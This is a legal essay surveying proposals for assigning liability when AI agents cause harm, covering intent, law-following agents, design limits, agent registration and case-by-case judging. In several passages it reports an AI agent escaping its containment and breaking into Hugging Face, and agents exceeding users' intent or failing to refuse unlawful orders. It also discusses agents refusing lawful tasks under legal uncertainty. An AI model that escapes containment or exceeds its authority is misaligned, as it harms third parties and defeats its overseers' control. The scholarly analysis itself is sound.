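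The law already has two ways of dealing with intentions that cannot be observed. Sometimes it assigns an intention. For example, people who know that their act is substantially certain to injure somebody count as having intended the injury. At other times it disregards intention, as when a court in a negligence case asks what a reasonable person would have done. Ayres and Balkin would use both methods. They would presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. Where the law requires a human to have acted recklessly, knowingly or on purpose, they would require reasonable care from those who design, maintain and use the AI. Where the law already sets a stricter standard, such as a fiduciary's, they would keep it.

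They also explain why liability can depend on intentions. A public figure in the United States who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Without that rule, people might be too frightened of a lawsuit to take part in public debate. This reason does not apply to software, which does not get frightened and has no freedom of its own to protect.

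Suppose someone asks a language model to list a man's crimes, and it invents several. Ayres and Balkin would treat the model like a defectively designed product. They would ask whether its designers took reasonable care in choosing the training data, filtering the output and testing the model, not whether the model meant to lie. The designers should also warn users, but a warning would not excuse a careless design. (The Georgia court in *Walters* later gave more weight to OpenAI's warnings.) Ordinary defamation law would still apply to a person who published the list, except that someone who had set out to produce damaging material, whether true or not, would count as having acted with malice.

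This approach fits the claims that have worked best against software so far, including disparate impact in the Workday case and negligence after the Hugging Face attack. It also supports the dissenting judges in *Quoine* and *Pintarich*, who considered how the trades or the letter would look to a reasonable outsider.

It remains unclear whose conduct the court should judge. The answer would matter if OpenAI had taken every reasonable precaution and its agents had broken into Hugging Face anyway. If the court compared the agents with a reasonable human security tester and attributed their conduct to OpenAI, the company would have to pay. If the court looked only at OpenAI's precautions, Hugging Face would get nothing, although an employer would often have to pay if a human tester had done the same. Ayres and Balkin support the first approach when they compare the user of an AI agent to a principal,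 but their defamation example follows the second. They also say that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human with software, and only the first approach would fully prevent that.

The proposal fits criminal law least well. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes intentional unauthorized access, and OpenAI's engineers, unlike its agents, can go to prison. The argument that intent requirements protect human freedom is a reason not to convict those engineers of hacking if they were only careless.

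*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) instead proposes factors for deciding when the law should treat AI-generated conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without making the AI a legal person. It draws on experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and developed their own strategies. Under these factors, a court might give some weight to the agent's remark that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". The court would still have to decide which human, if any, deserved punishment.

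### Agents that refuse and agents that cannot

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe and three co-authors argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings should themselves have a legal duty to obey the law, and that developers should build them to refuse illegal acts even when refusing frustrates the user. They define AI agents as systems that can do computer-based tasks as well as human experts, and point out that humans already use computers to commit many crimes and torts.

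Legal scholars tended to imagine that programmers would have to hard-code the law into AI systems. O'Keefe and his co-authors think this is unnecessary, because these systems can already reason about laws written in ordinary language. Future agents might be able to work out which law applies, keep track of changes to it and ask for help with difficult cases. The proposal does not necessarily make the software a legal person.

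The experiments with die rolls and tax reports show why refusals matter. The proposal might also help with vicarious liability, which requires a wrong by the agent. A statute that gave AI agents legal duties could make a breach of those duties count as a wrong, but it would also have to make the company liable for that wrong.

The proposal is hardest to apply when people disagree about what the law requires. Between the two rulings on Comet in 2026, an agent built to follow the law would have had to decide whether to buy its user a kettle on Amazon. If it refused, the user would have lost a service that turned out to be lawful under the CFAA, and if it went ahead, it would have risked the appeal going the other way. Human lawyers face the same difficulty, but a lawyer's caution affects a few clients, whereas a provider's choice affects everyone who uses its agent. The duty also doesn't cover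 many ordinary disputes, such as when an agent orders too many lamps, because the agent has done nothing illegal.

Cheong and colleagues note that current AI agents routinely fail to refuse unlawful instructions. This is mainly an objection about timing, since O'Keefe and his co-authors describe what developers should build, but it is a reason not to rely on refusals alone.

Desai and Riedl argue that good software design limits AI agents better than rules made for humans do. They treat agency law as a "specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet", and look to computer science for ways of meeting it. Their main example is the application programming interface, or API, through which one program sends requests to another. The receiving program controls which requests it accepts, so a shop's API can reject any order above a limit, however many times the agent tries.

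The proposed principles respond to some dramatic fears. One scholar has suggested that an AI agent might call in a bomb threat if a student asked it for help coping with a boring class. An agent without access to a telephone or an email account could not do that, even if it decided to.

Desai and Riedl also want better value alignment, because an agent with limited access can still choose badly within those limits. They found that computer scientists' theories of agents leave out loyalty and conflicts of interest. Agency law could help those theories cover both. They also want agents to explain their plans before acting, when mistakes can still be corrected without loss. A user who saw "1,000 lamps, $20,000" in a plan would have stopped the order.

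All this would prevent many small losses, but OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face by escaping an environment designed to contain them. Comet shows another weakness, because an agent that clicks through a website as a person would does not need the site's API. Desai and Riedl could fairly answer that OpenAI's barrier was poor, and that laws against hacking do not stop every human hacker either. But better engineering will not determine who bears the loss when a design fails.

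### A human whom the law can find

Shruti Rajagopalan, a senior research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, argues that there must always be a human whom the law can find and hold to account. In the abstract of her paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, she writes that for two thousand years the law has treated some nonhuman things as persons, including Roman associations, companies, Hindu idols, Islamic endowments and rivers. Humans in official roles have always acted for them, and the law could "locate, question, prosecute, and replace" those people. AI agents reverse this arrangement because they act without legal status, and sometimes without an identifiable human in the responsible role.

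Rajagopalan divides AI agents into those that one firm builds and runs, those whose developer and deployer are separate but known, and those whose developer and deployer nobody can identify. She tests each group against agency law, products liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability. All five fail for the third group because there is no one to hold responsible. Making the software a legal person would not help much, since the victim could name it in a lawsuit but would have no representative to question, no assets to claim and no way to stop the agent.

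According to an essay in Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026), Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed in mid-2026 that AI agents should be able to own and manage corporations and bear responsibility for them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari asked what the law could do to something with no money to lose and no body to imprison. The objection about money is weaker than the one about imprisonment, because a corporation can hold money that its victims could claim. But Rajagopalan argues in the same essay that "only humans respond to the incentives the law creates", so the threat of losing that money would not necessarily make software behave better.

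Her alternative borrows from the rules for ships, aircraft, drones, driverless cars and commercial road vehicles. It has six layers: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability throughout the agent's life, and a power to suspend the agent. Werbach's *Agents, Inc* also proposes a register, but takes more from company law. Limited liability would encourage people to register their agents, and courts could remove that protection when necessary.

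The Hugging Face attack shows why this matters. The public learned whose agents were responsible only when OpenAI came forward, which a criminal would not have done. The proposal also explains why Albania's decree put the prime minister in charge of Diella.

Utah's prescription trial is a harder case for this proposal. It is easy to identify the clinician whose name is on a renewal, but that achieves little when the clinician had no contact with the patient and faces no discipline for relying on the AI. The proposal would be better if it required a human who could have prevented the harm, and Kolt's test for liability could help to identify that person.

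Another objection is that people with something to hide will not register. Anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model, one whose developer lets others download it. Registration works for ships because ports can turn away those without papers. Banks, cloud companies and large platforms could similarly refuse to deal with unregistered agents, but some agents would remain beyond reach, and the rule would make life harder for hobbyists.

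### Deciding one case at a time

Dean Ball doubts that anyone can design such a system in advance, because no person or small group can foresee all the complications of a general-purpose technology. In *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in 2024, he argues that judges should instead update agency law gradually as disputes arise, ideally in a new kind of court or arbitration body for AI agents.

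Ball trusts this method because judges have already dealt with a wide variety of disputes. Suppose a man hired to move furniture stops to buy packing tape, which he needs for the job, and a lottery ticket, which he doesn't, and hits a car on the way. Courts have probably seen a very similar case. Dickinson also opposes calls to "future proof" the law against new technology, arguing that the future needs protection from the law.

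Experience with older statutes gives some support to the case for general principles. The American rule on errors in electronic contracts and the EU's rule on payment buttons both assume a human at the screen, so they fit AI agents badly. Lawmakers who write detailed rules for today's AI agents could easily make the same mistake.

Ball also relies on a principle. He starts from the tool view and holds users responsible for what their AI does on their behalf, including crimes, unless the AI "wildly violates" the scope of its work. The user agreement, the developer's standing instructions and the user's request define that scope. His example of a violation is an agent that is supposed to book a flight and kidnaps an airline executive's son to get the tickets. The exception resembles what Yao calls autonomous drift. Most disputes will be about the user's budget and travel dates, and for those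 Ball is content to say that it depends. He therefore disagrees with the other scholars mainly about how much to decide before those disputes arise.

Waiting for courts to settle the law has drawbacks, because they can only decide the cases that people bring. Nearly four years after Mobley sued Workday, no court has decided whether the company's software discriminated. Moffatt won sooner, but that decision doesn't bind any court. A traveller who has lost $1,800 on a hotel booking is unlikely to pay for an appeal that would clarify the law for everyone.

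Pattison and colleagues want a public debate about access for AI agents before platforms and AI companies settle the matter privately, through terms of service, technical barriers and negotiated deals. By the time a court considers the question, an entire industry may already depend on those private arrangements.

A judge hearing a dispute about one booking cannot set up Rajagopalan's register or make every provider buy insurance. Judges also should not extend a criminal statute to careless developers after they have acted, because people are entitled to know in advance what is a crime. Legislators could deal with these matters, and with gaps that have already appeared, without trying to predict the technology. Ball's method is better suited to questions such as what a reasonable user expects from "a good hotel", which no statute could answer in detail.

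### Which proposals fit together

Many of these proposals are compatible because they address different questions. Suppose a traveller asks an AI agent to book a hotel in New York. Pattison and colleagues' principle lets the agent use the travel site. Desai and Riedl's design makes it show its plan before paying, and O'Keefe's makes it refuse to use a stolen discount code. If it makes a valid booking, the traveller owes the hotel the money under the tool view. If it chose that hotel because of a commission, Lee's version of loyalty gives the traveller a claim against the provider. If it broke into the hotel's computers to get a room, Ayres and Balkin would ask whether those responsible had taken reasonable care, and the hotel could identify them from Rajagopalan's register.

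Some proposals that seem to conflict could be reconciled. Pattison and colleagues would let certain agents visit websites without naming their users, while Rajagopalan wants every agent to be traceable. Both would be possible if the website saw only a valid credential and a registrar kept the user's name, disclosing it if a court ordered it to.

DeMott and O'Keefe are harder to reconcile, because a tool does not owe duties to anyone. The difference would matter if a careful company's agent broke the law. If the agent were only a tool, the company's care could be a good defence to a negligence claim. If the agent had duties of its own, and a statute made the company liable when the agent breached them, the company would have to pay however careful it had been.

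The tool view also conflicts with Kolt's approach when an agent harms a stranger. If a patient's agent damages a hospital's billing system while comparing prices, and "the user answers" is a rule about harm as well as contracts, the hospital should claim from the patient. Kolt would hold responsible whoever could have prevented the damage, almost certainly the agent's provider. The law could make both liable, but a patient who only wanted to compare prices would have good reason to object. Kolt's answer seems clearly better here, and the tool view is easier to defend as a rule about who is bound by a contract.

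The proposals also conflict over loyalty. Pattison and colleagues, who include Kolt, hope for agents that act "scrupulously in their principals' interest", but in *Governing AI Agents* Kolt argues that single-minded loyalty to one user is not enough, and that agents should promote a wider range of interests. One of Kolt's examples is an agent that runs an online business and buys products with an egregious environmental impact. If those products are legal and the cheapest available, a loyal agent would buy them, and O'Keefe's law-following agent would have no reason to refuse. An agent built to serve wider interests might buy something else, and the business owner would then pay more because of a choice somebody else had made.
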